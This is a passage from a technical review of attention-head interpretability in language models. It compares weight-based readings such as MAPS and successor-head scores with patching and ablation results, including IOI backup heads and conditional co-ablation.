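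The dependence on subject matter doesn't contradict the weights, though it is surprising for a rule that supposedly covers the whole vocabulary. The OV matrix doesn't determine how strongly earlier layers predict the copy, or whether the model knows the fact well enough to predict it once the copy is weaker. For instance, Dotsinski and colleagues found that rephrasing the second sentence as a question markedly reduced the false answer's logit, which would leave less for a copy suppressor to reduce. A fair test would compare subjects for which earlier layers predict the copy equally strongly.

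The account fits larger models less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialisation, with support for the fact spread over many heads. *All's Fair in Love and Love* reports no other example as clear as head 10.7, although heads whose OV matrices had mostly negative eigenvalues appeared repeatedly in Llama models. Their weights suggest that they can suppress whatever they attend to, but showing whether they suppress copying would require tests like those on head 10.7.

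### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why training produces a head like this. The head may curb overconfidence, as Wang and colleagues had speculated. Head 10.7's direct effect makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more so. The head may also correct naive copying by earlier heads. Or it may offset a side effect of using one matrix for embedding and unembedding, which biases a model toward repeating the current token. This third reason can't fully explain copy suppression, because a weaker form also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

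They suggested checking whether suppression develops alongside copying during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since measured both on IOI throughout the training of three Pythia models. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, Pythia-160M preferred the repeated name, choosing the correct one in only 31.7% of cases. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this preference to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repetition raised the logit difference by 0.80.

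Head 8.9, the strongest suppressor of the repeated name in the finished model, was barely active at that stage. It gave the name's second mention under 1% of its attention, compared with 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training. Copying therefore appeared before suppression, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct it. Dahiya and Blondin caution that the order might instead reflect the training data.

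Head 8.9 isn't a direct counterpart of head 10.7, because it helps with IOI by lowering the wrong name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin selected it because removing it hurt the answer most, a criterion that would exclude head 10.7. Head 8.9 may attend to the repeated name because earlier heads predict that name, which would make it a copy suppressor, or because the name occurs twice. Its attention and its effect on the logits fit both explanations.

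Dahiya and Blondin showed that much of the ability is in the head's own weights. They copied its query, key, value and output weights from the finished model into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35% of the gap to the finished model. Equivalent transplants closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. A natural next step would be to compute the table N for head 8.9, since a strong diagonal would favour the copy suppression explanation.

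## Choosing heads by weights first, then removing them

In most of the cases so far, researchers noticed a head by running the model and read its weights afterwards. Elhelo and Geva reversed the order. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), scores every head for a chosen operation using only the model's weights. They then removed the highest-scoring heads and checked whether the model could still perform the operation. They released the work in 2024 and published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025.

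### How MAPS scores a head

MAPS starts from the vocabulary reading M = E · W_OV · U. An operation is a relation R between tokens, such as "country to capital", and a list D_R of token pairs (s, t) stands for the relation. The relation score is the share of pairs for which the head strongly promotes t when it attends to s:

φ_R(M) = (number of pairs in D_R with t among the top k tokens in row s of M) / (number of pairs in D_R).

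To test the pair (France, Paris), we take the row of M for "France", rank the whole vocabulary by the scores in that row, and check whether "Paris" is in the top k. Pythia's vocabulary has 32 country-capital pairs in which both names are single tokens. A head that passes on 24 of them scores 0.75. The copy score is the special case in which s and t are the same token. To look for suppression, we reverse the sign of the row before ranking it.

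Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most relations. They raised it to 25 for Llama 3.1, because its larger vocabulary contains more tokens for the same idea and variants of one word can fill the top places. For copying, they used stricter values of 1 and 3. The 15% threshold for implementing a relation amounts to just five countries for "country to capital" in Pythia.

That threshold is low, so they also tested it on random matrices with the same average and spread as the trained ones. In five of their six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. A head that passes has therefore almost certainly learned something about the relation, but it may still get most of the pairs wrong.

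The full list has 20 relations of four kinds: algorithmic (such as copying a word or giving its first letter), factual, linguistic and translation. Besides GPT-2 xl, the models are Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B, Pythia 12B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. For every model except Llama 3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva passed the embeddings through the first MLP, as in other vocabulary readings. They skipped this step for the 70B model because the results looked better without it, so the method may need some tuning even though it doesn't need a task.

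Testing heads against a list of relations can reveal only the relations on that list, so Elhelo and Geva also started with each head and looked for a pattern to describe. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they found the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix enlarges most relative to their original length. They gave these tokens, each with its five highest-scoring outputs, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads. For head 16.11 of Pythia 6.9B, for instance, the pattern was extending a period of time, from weeks to months and from months to years.

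Human judges checked about 270 of these heads, and in 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern. In most of the other cases, GPT-4o described a pattern that the judges couldn't see. Its descriptions are based only on the weights and weren't tested causally, so the evidence for MAPS comes from the fixed list of relations.

### Weight scores and the heads' actual outputs

Before removing any heads, Elhelo and Geva checked whether heads write what their weights predict. They ran each model on short prompts such as "This is a document about England", multiplied each head's output at the last token by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether "London" was in the top k tokens. They scored each head by the share of pairs, such as England and London, that passed this test. They then computed the correlation between this score and the one from the weights across all the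 heads in each model.

They did this twice. In the version without context, they forced each head to put all its attention on the last token, here "England". In the version with context, each head attended wherever it normally would.

| Relation | Llama 3.1 8B, without / with context | Pythia 12B, without / with | GPT-2 xl, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.97 / 0.70 |
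| Copying | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 0.95 / 0.65 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.88 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.61 / 0.20 |

Forcing the attention leaves only a few reasons for the two scores to differ, mainly that MAPS ignores the value biases and what the earlier layers add to the head's input. A correlation of 0.67 for "word to last letter" means these omissions already matter a good deal for that relation.

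The further fall to 0.36 occurs because some heads whose OV matrices would turn a word into its last letter attend to other tokens in these prompts, so their output reflects those tokens instead. Elhelo and Geva describe this as a head switching its operation with context. In the terms used here, the head has the same capacity in both versions but its use differs. For name copying, there is no fall in Llama 3.1 8B but a fall from 0.86 to 0.57 in Pythia 12B, so the agreement in Llama doesn't hold in every model.

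The high correlations depend on very few heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and only three reach 15% for name copying. If three heads score high on both measures and nearly all the others score about zero on both, the correlation will be close to 1 however the rest are ordered. The figure of 0.95 is good evidence that the weights can be used to find the heads that write names, but weak evidence that a head scoring 0.10 copies names more than one scoring 0.05.

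Both scores also leave out how much a head writes, because they use only the ranking of tokens. Suppose a head puts 10% of its attention on "England" and 90% on a token for which it writes almost nothing. "London" would still come first in its output, but at a tenth of the strength. The head would count as a perfect match between weights and behaviour, even though removing it might change nothing.

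MAPS can analyze only single tokens, but its scores seem to hold for longer names too. Elhelo and Geva repeated the experiment with inputs that the model splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and setting, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower.

### Removing the heads in Pythia 12B

For each of 13 relations, Elhelo and Geva wrote prompts that require the model to apply the relation, such as "The capital of France is". For name copying, the prompt gives two examples and then a new name, as in "John-> John; Donna-> Donna; Walt->". They zero-ablated the heads with the highest relation scores, at the last token only, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. They removed up to 150 heads in most models and up to 250 in Llama 3.1 70B, skipped heads with a score of zero, and stopped early if accuracy reached zero.

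There were two controls. One removed the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the chosen set, and averaged the results over five draws. The other removed the chosen heads but tested the model on up to five other relations.

| Relation (Pythia 12B) | Heads scoring 15% or more | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads | Other tasks, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
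| Name copying | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| Copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| Country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 22 | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.79 |
| Word to first letter | 13 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.63 |

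Without the 75 heads for capitals, Pythia 12B can't name a single capital in the test, yet it does the other tasks as well as before. Nobody had used a task to choose the heads. Name copying shows the same contrast less completely. Removing the comparative heads has a less specific effect, since accuracy on the other tasks also falls by about a third.

The other tasks are a more useful control than the random heads. Elhelo and Geva drew the random heads from the whole model, whereas the heads that MAPS finds are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so removing the two sets could have different effects just because of their layers. A difference in layers can't explain why removing the same heads ruins the model's ability to name capitals but spares other tasks.

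But the choice of control tasks makes it more likely that removing heads will appear to harm only the target task. Elhelo and Geva used a relation as a control only if fewer than 15% of the target heads also implement it. Many heads implement several relations, so this rule excludes the tasks that removal is most likely to harm. In Pythia 6.9B, no task qualified as a control for either kind of copying. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the labelled heads implement relations from more than one of the four kinds, compared with 20% in Pythia 12B, and removing heads harms other tasks more. Removing the GPT-2 xl heads that map objects to their categories lowered accuracy on the one control task from 0.71 to 0.41.

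### Smaller effects in Llama 3.1

Removing heads often does less damage in Llama 3.1. In the 70B model, removing 133 heads lowered accuracy on "country to language" from 0.96 to 0.90, whereas accuracy on the same relation fell from 1.00 to 0.08 in Pythia 12B. Accuracy at turning nouns into pronouns stayed at 0.98 in both Llama models. In the 8B model, accuracy dropped more than it did for both controls in nine of 11 relations.

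Name copying is an exception. It fell from 1.00 to 0.13 in the 8B model and from 0.99 to 0.05 in the 70B model, further than in Pythia 12B. Ordinary copying in the 8B model fell from 1.00 to 0.06, although only two heads reach the 15% threshold and the higher score is 0.18. Either those two heads are crucial, or many heads that MAPS wouldn't label as copying heads contribute to copying.

A small drop may mean that the model doesn't use the heads on that prompt, or that backup components take over. Elhelo and Geva zeroed the heads only at the last token, so the model could also have worked out the answer at an earlier position and passed it on. Huang cites pruning experiments in which researchers removed many heads without hurting a model's overall performance, and cautions that a head that can be removed may still have been doing something specific to a task. The Llama results support the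 weight readings less than the Pythia results do, but they don't show that the readings are wrong.

### What removing a whole set can show

The ablations test heads together as a set, and that set is much larger than the one MAPS would label. For name copying in Pythia 12B, 23 heads pass the threshold, but Elhelo and Geva removed 150, about a tenth of the model's 1,440 heads. If only ten of the 150 wrote the answer, removing all 150 would still ruin performance on the task, and removing the random sets would still look harmless because they contain none of the ten. The other 140 heads would then seem important too.

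The experiment measures neither precision nor recall. Measuring precision would require testing the heads one at a time, or at least reporting how accuracy falls as more heads are removed. Measuring recall would require a separate search for important heads by patching. Even when removing the set drops accuracy to zero, heads outside it may still matter, because the model may need both groups. When accuracy stays well above zero, as with copying at 0.68, components outside the set are enough to produce many of the answers.

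MAPS also uses only the OV matrix, so it can't show which of the 150 heads attend to the name when the model processes the final arrow. It can't represent functions that involve a token's position either.

Zero ablation, unlike patching, also removes a head's constant output. If we patched "The capital of France is" from "The capital of Italy is", the signal that the answer should be a capital would survive, but zeroing a head can remove it. Zeroing many heads at once can have large side effects. In Pythia 6.9B, zeroing 124 random heads cut accuracy on comparatives from 0.52 to 0.25. Zeroing random heads did little damage in Pythia 12B, so side effects are less of a concern there, but random heads may not share the constant outputs of the chosen heads.

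Two papers from 2026 explicitly separate these tests. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* distinguishes heads whose output has a certain geometry, heads whose restoration should raise the probability of the right answer, and heads whose removal changes the model's behaviour. It tests for the last kind by removing larger and larger sets of heads. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* uses ablation to identify heads with a causal effect, but not to assign them a meaning.

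MAPS has an advantage here because it labels heads from their weights and tests their causal effect in a separate experiment. The heads it chose for "country to capital" turned out to be necessary for naming capitals, which would be unlikely if the label were wrong for all of them. The 2026 paper also uses a test that could narrow the result down. After an ablation, it restores selected activations from the original run and measures what fraction of the damage disappears. If restoring the 23 labelled name-copying heads while leaving the other 127 at zero recovered most of the accuracy, the threshold would have picked out the heads that matter.

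### Successor heads

Earlier work on a single relation had compared weights and ablation results one head at a time. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

Their weight score covers eight kinds of sequence: numerals up to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. They use the vocabulary reading with the first MLP included. A head passes for "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

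This test is stricter than MAPS because "Tuesday" must rank first rather than in the top ten, but looser because it competes only with the other days rather than the whole vocabulary. A head could therefore pass while raising the logit of "morning" more than that of "Tuesday". The overall threshold of one half is much higher than 15%, and a head that ranked the tokens at random would get only about one day in seven right and even fewer numerals.

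Because the score includes the first MLP, Gould and colleagues tested whether the MLP does the incrementing and the head only passes on the result. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, they used a trained decoder, the tuned lens, to estimate what the model would predict from the residual stream just after the first MLP. The decoder predicted the successor less than 1% of the time and more often predicted a common next word, such as "time" after "first". The head is therefore necessary for the step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" on this route.

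Head 12.0 is the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B, with a score eight times that of the next head. This gap leaves no doubt about which head to choose from the weights, so 12.0 is a much better test of a weight reading than a set of 150 heads.

### Ablating the successor head

Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text, each 512 tokens long. At every token, they replaced head 12.0's direct contribution to the output with its average, while later layers still received the original. They also collected 64 prompts that require the model to continue a numbered list, such as one that contains "(A)" and ends at the next opening bracket. In all 64, ablating head 12.0 lowered the correct token's logit more than ablating any other head did.

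The weights and the ablation thus select the same head out of 384. The 64 prompts are closer to one success than to 64 independent ones, because one head could easily dominate every list in the sample, but the chance of picking that head at random is only 1 in 384. The test compares the head only with other heads and doesn't measure whether the model still gets the answer right without it. The result therefore doesn't quite establish that the head is needed for numbered lists, though Gould and colleagues take it as evidence of that.

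On ordinary text, incrementing accounts for only part of what the head does. Gould and colleagues sorted the tokens where ablating it raised the loss into four behaviours. In succession, the next token is the successor of one that the head attends to. In acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", the last letter matches the first letter of the word the head attends to most. The head also copies earlier tokens, and it predicts tokens that come later in a sequence without being the immediate successor, such as "third" after "first".

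With mean ablation of the direct effect, succession accounts for 38.2% of the head's benefit, and 28.7% falls outside all four behaviours. The researchers repeated the analysis with other ablations. A "resampled" ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a random piece of text, and the indirect effect is the head's influence through later layers.

| Ablation | Succession | Acronyms | Later in sequence | Copying |
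|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, resampled | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Total effect, mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total effect, resampled | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |
| Indirect effect, mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |

Succession accounts for a much larger share of the head's direct effect than of its indirect effect, as we would expect if the vocabulary reading describes the head's direct path to the logits. The label is correct for that path and for the head's most common use, but it covers at most about two-fifths of the head's benefit.

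Testing more relations might have revealed more from the weights. MAPS includes "word to first letter", which is close to what an acronym requires, and one OV matrix can store that mapping for ordinary words and succession for numbers and days. The preference for later tokens is visible in the weights, since head 12.0 favours later ordinals over earlier ones when given "fifth". A weight reading can therefore be right about the relation it tests but miss several others that a different task uses.

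### Heads that patching finds on the greater-than task

A task that requires larger numbers is a natural place to look for successor heads. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. They measured success as the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, a difference that averaged 81.7%. Their counterfactual sentence changes the start year to 1701, so a patched component that depends on the start year acts as if nearly every end year were valid.

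Path patching directly to the logits identified the last four MLPs and one attention head, 9.1. Tracing the inputs of those MLPs added six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Hanna and colleagues ran this circuit on the original inputs and the rest of the model on the counterfactual ones, which preserved 89.5% of the original probability difference.

These heads attend to the start year, but they don't seem to increment it. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix and found that the heads boost the start year itself, "32" in the example, more than any other token. The MLPs do the comparison, and MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years above 32. So although the task is to predict a larger number, most of the heads that patching finds behave like copying heads. Someone who searched the weights for succession would probably have missed them.

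Head 9.1 may be different, since it is the only head with a strong direct effect on the answer. Copying "32" can't raise the probability difference, because 32 isn't a valid end year. If the head's direct contribution helps, the head must do more than copy. A successor head would promote 33 and perhaps later years too. Gould and colleagues found a successor head in GPT-2 small but don't give its layer and number, and Hanna and colleagues don't test their heads for succession. These papers therefore don't show whether 9.1 is that successor head, though computing 9.1's succession score would take minutes.

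A comparison with induction heads is more informative. Four of the seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10) are among the five treated as induction heads in Wang's communication map of GPT-2 small. Seven heads picked at random from layers 5 to 9, where all of these heads are, would include at least four of the five about once in 2,900 draws. The prompt also suits induction, because "17" appears twice and "32" followed it the first time. An induction head would attend to "32" and copy it, which is what Hanna and colleagues observed.

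The induction label comes from behaviour, so this isn't agreement between patching and weights. Head 8.11 does connect the two. It has a high name-copying score based on its weights and is missing from the IOI circuit, but patching selects it on the greater-than task, where it appears to copy a number.

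## Copying heads that show no effect on the task

There are other heads like 8.11. Elhelo and Geva scored GPT-2 small's 144 heads for name copying, and 15 of those that passed have no role in Wang and colleagues' account of IOI. The model may have far more capacity for copying names than it uses on this task. But the weight scores could also be misleading, or patching could have missed heads that matter.

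### Counting the extra heads

Twenty-four heads pass the test for copying names, including the three name movers and six of the eight backup name movers. That leaves 15 others. (The p-value that Elhelo and Geva report for a test on the remaining heads fits a group of exactly 15.) They plot the scores of all 144 heads, but in the text they name only one of the 15, head 8.11.

| Group | Heads | Pass for copying names |
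|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 6 of 8 |
| Rest of the IOI circuit | 15 heads | 0 of 15 |
| Outside the circuit | 118 heads, including 8.11 | 15 of 118 |

Precision and recall depend on whether backup heads count as hits. Wang and colleagues found these heads only after ablating the name movers, so they count if the question is which heads can help produce the correct name when needed, but not if it is which heads matter in the intact model.

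| Heads that count as hits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers only | 3/24 = 0.13 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Name movers and backups | 9/24 = 0.38 | 9/11 = 0.82 |

The top row is the one to compare with patching on the intact model, and in it seven out of eight labelled heads are false positives as predictions about IOI. If one labelled 24 heads at random, all three name movers would be among them about 0.4% of the time, or 12% of the time if all 24 labels and all three name movers were in the last four layers. The second row is harder to explain by chance, since nine or more of the 11 would be among the 24 in about one in a million draws from the whole model, and in about 2% of draws from the last four layers. The copy score is therefore informative about the backups, even though they contribute little in the intact model.

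Recall on the full circuit is 11 of 26 heads, or 0.42, if the two negative name movers count as correctly labelled suppressors. But 13 of the 15 missed heads do something other than write names, such as detecting the repetition, so we wouldn't expect a copy score to find them.

Elhelo and Geva's paper reports 25 previously unrecognised heads in GPT-2 small. Some of these must suppress names, but the paper doesn't give the split. If the 25 include the six backups, 21 copy names and 4 suppress them. Otherwise, 15 copy and 10 suppress. Both negative name movers pass the suppression test, so recall for suppression is 2 out of 2. Precision is 2 out of 6 in the first case and 2 out of 12 in the second. One of the two backups that MAPS misses is a negative one, presumably 9.7.

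For GPT-2 medium the figure is 46, which seems to combine 31 heads that copy names with 15 that map countries to capitals. If so, a head on both lists counts twice. Elhelo and Geva compared their results with circuits that Merullo and colleagues published in 2024. They found all the heads that this earlier work describes as moving names or producing capitals, but they left out, without explanation, five heads that one of its diagrams labels as movers.

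Copying heads that show no effect on the task become rarer in larger models. The share of heads that pass the name-copying test is 17% in GPT-2 small, 6% in GPT-2 xl and under 2% in Pythia 12B. It is 0.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the test for that model accepts a name among the top three tokens. One likely reason is that, as Elhelo and Geva found, smaller models tend to implement more relations per head. The low precision in GPT-2 small may therefore overstate the problem for newer models.

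### Is the threshold too loose?

The 15% threshold is only 20 of the 132 names on the GPT-2 list. A head that barely passed would fail to put the right name first in most IOI sentences, so calling it an unused name mover would overstate its ability.

Chance is a lesser concern, because at the rate found for random matrices in GPT-2 xl, fewer than one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would pass by luck. Elhelo and Geva also repeated their forced-attention test on the 15 heads. The heads' outputs correlated at 0.94 with the scores from the weights, so the weights predict well what these heads write when they attend to a name.

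As with the correlations for whole models, a few strong copiers could account for this figure, and the rest may be marginal. But the threshold can't explain 8.11, whose score of 0.88 would pass almost any cut-off. Recomputing precision with cut-offs of 50% and 80% would show how many of the others also pass.

### Attention to other tokens, or to both names

Some of the 15 heads may attend to other tokens. When Elhelo and Geva let head 8.11 attend freely, it ranked the right name first for only 23% of names after "This is a document about". It did so for 92% on a prompt that gave two examples of repeating a name and then a third name to repeat. The head's weights are the same for both prompts, so the difference must come mostly from where it attends.

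Elhelo and Geva didn't measure the 15 heads' attention on IOI sentences. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how strongly heads attend from the last token to the correct name. The documented backup heads averaged 0.19 and other heads averaged 0.03. Most heads therefore attend only weakly to the correct name on this task, which is probably the most common reason the 15 have no visible effect. A few of the other heads could still attend to it strongly, since 0.03 is an average over many heads.

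A head can also copy both names equally, like head C in the invented example with three identical copy scores. Detecting such a head requires measuring its effect on each name's logit separately. Two of the backup name movers behave this way in the intact model.

### Can other heads mask a copying head?

A third possibility is that a head writes the correct name, but other heads compensate when researchers remove it. This can't explain why the first search for name movers missed the 15. Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits, which other heads can't compensate for, so they would have found a head that wrote strongly in favour of the correct name.

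But the name movers might instead mask another head by suppressing its contribution, for example by changing what it attends to. That head would contribute little in the intact model but start to contribute if the name movers failed. Path patching in the intact model would correctly show a small direct effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head has nothing to do with IOI.

The order of the layers rules this out for some heads. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and information only flows to later layers. Head 8.11 is in an earlier layer than all three name movers, so its output can't depend on them. If it does nothing on IOI, the cause must be where it attends or what it writes.

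### What the backup name movers did before the ablation

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and kept the heads with a positive effect above 2% that didn't already belong to another group.

They describe the cutoff as arbitrary, and it affects the count of extra copying heads. Any head below the cutoff is treated as outside the circuit, so some of the 15 could be weak backup heads.

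In the intact model, the eight behave quite differently from one another:

| Heads | Behaviour before the ablation |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Resemble name movers in what they attend to and copy |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to the correct name and the first mention of the repeated name, and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first mention of the repeated name, and copies it |
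| 9.7 | Attends to the second mention of the repeated name |

The paper's main text describes head 9.7 as copying the second mention of a name, but the appendix describes it as writing negatively, which would lower that name's logit. The appendix's description fits better with 9.7 being on a list of heads that help the answer, since copying the wrong name would hurt.

Half of the backups were therefore already doing a weak version of the name movers' job. "Backup" is also a loose label for 9.0 and 9.7. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer as these two heads, and 10.0 is in a later one, so ablating the name movers can't change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 at the last token. Those outputs can still become more important to the answer once the name movers are gone.

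Head 10.6 is an example of a later head whose effect changes when other heads are removed. Gong and colleagues found that in the intact model it puts 0.29 of its attention on the correct name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After they removed the name movers, it added 0.21.

### How much of the repair comes from backups

McGrath and colleagues called this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023. Rushing and Nanda showed in 2024 that self-repair doesn't require a backup head. One mechanism they identified is rescaling by layer norm. If removing a head lowers the residual stream's standard deviation by 10%, every remaining contribution to the logits grows by about 11%, including contributions from heads unrelated to the task. Another is "anti-erasure", in which a component that normally cancels part of a head's output cancels less when that head is removed.

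Gong and colleagues added up the heads' direct contributions to the IOI logit difference before and after setting the name movers' outputs to zero:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The rows for the heads don't add up exactly to the last row because other components contribute too. The logit difference fell by 11% here, compared with 5% in the original experiment, which used mean ablation and a wider range of sentences.

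Removing the name movers took away 2.5, of which the backups restored only about 1.1. The other heads restored about 1.2, so the usual explanation, that eight heads take over, accounts for roughly half of the repair. Much of the other half probably comes from the negative name movers, which now have less to suppress. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, head 10.7 began to help the answer.

The backup heads respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of 25% instead of removing them, the backups' outputs grew at each step, by about 15% in total. The outputs of a random set of heads barely changed.

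### Conditional co-ablation

Self-repair means that a small effect from ablating one head is poor evidence against its copying label. Gong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model in which the support for the right answer is

q + (1 − q) · b.

Here q is 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they aren't, and b is the same for a backup. When the name movers are present, the support is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient for b is zero. When the name movers are removed, the support equals b. If a backup is completely dormant, its activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model may not distinguish it from an irrelevant head.

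Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice. It ablates the head in the intact model and records the change in the output. It then removes the name movers, ablates the head as well, and records the further change. A head's score is the second effect minus the first:

growth = E(effect with the name movers removed) − E(effect in the intact model).

E is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't count, since this wouldn't change the model's predictions. The subtraction matters because some heads are important in both conditions. If ablating a head has an effect of 0.50 either way, its growth is zero, whereas a backup that goes from 0.01 to 0.09 has a growth of 0.08. (These numbers are invented, but the documented backups' average growth was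 in fact 0.076.)

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight documented backup heads placed. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking by | AUC | Backups in the top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 | 0 |
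| Effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 | 1 |
| Growth from one to the other | 0.941 | 4 |
| Ratio of the second effect to the first | 0.984 | 5.75 (average of four runs) |

The AUC of 0.941 makes the result look better than it is in practice, since half of the top eight heads aren't documented backups. The top 20 heads by growth score include six of the eight documented backups. The ratio does better on this task, but Gong and colleagues prefer growth, partly because dividing by a tiny intact effect can make the ratio unstable.

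Three controls support the method. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method could score well just by favouring late heads, but the AUC was still 0.909 among heads in those layers. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at a similar depth, causing similar damage, the AUC for finding the same backups fell to about 0.40. When they held layer norm's scaling fixed, the backups kept 81% of their growth, so the result isn't mainly a side effect of rescaling.

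The evidence beyond IOI name movers is weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, growth correlated positively with an independent measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by growth did more to complete a partial induction circuit than random heads, but they did more than the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

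### Telling an idle head from a masked one

Ablating a copying head both before and after removing the name movers can show whether it is idle or masked. Ablating an idle head has no effect either time, while ablating a masked one has an effect the second time. This tests only whether the head backs up the name movers, so a head that appears idle might still back up another part of the circuit.

Ablation growth doesn't show whether a head changed its behaviour, because the head may have written the same thing all along while the name movers made its contribution redundant. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. Freezing the eight backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so part of the repair depends on these heads changing what they write. Freezing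 the eight heads with the most ablation growth lowered it by 0.90, although only four of them are documented backups. Freezing random sets of heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some random sets probably matter about as much as the backups.

A dormant backup should still have a copying OV matrix even when its activation and gradient look unremarkable, so it may be detectable from its weights, which are not among the measurements that fail in the toy model. Gong and colleagues used this in a separate test without removing the name movers. They selected heads that attend from the last token to the correct name and have an OV matrix that copies names. The three with the largest direct contributions were the name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They excluded these and any head that contributed nearly as much as the weakest of them, which left five weak contributors.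 Three are documented backups, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6.

Ranking heads by ordinary ablation gives these five an AUC of 0.444, slightly worse than chance, while ranking them by growth gives 0.983. The five also contributed more to the repair than other heads from the same layers with similar effects in the intact model. After the name movers were removed, freezing the five lowered the logit difference by 0.51, compared with 0.13 for the matched heads. So a copy score and an attention pattern, both measured before any ablation, predicted which heads would become important. But these comparisons pool all five heads, so the known backups may account for much of the result, and the evidence for 11.1 and 11.6 individually is weaker.

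Those two heads are probably among the 15 that Elhelo and Geva found outside the circuit. If so, at least two of the 15 attend to the correct name on IOI, and inattention can't explain the whole group. Conditional co-ablation on all of GPT-2 small takes about six seconds on one GPU, so sorting the remaining heads would take little compute. For each head, one would record its attention to the two names, its effect on each name's logit, and how much that effect grows when the name movers are removed. One could then repeat the test with the eight documented backups also removed, to find heads that back up the backups.

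## The same weights on different prompts

Some of the extra copying heads may matter on a different prompt. One way to test this is to patch the same model on two tasks, since its weights stay fixed while the prompts change. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this with GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, comparing IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the model must pick the right colour from a list.

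### Two tasks that require a choice

GPT-2 medium gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in all 1,000 IOI examples. In Colored Objects, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. A solved example with three other objects comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

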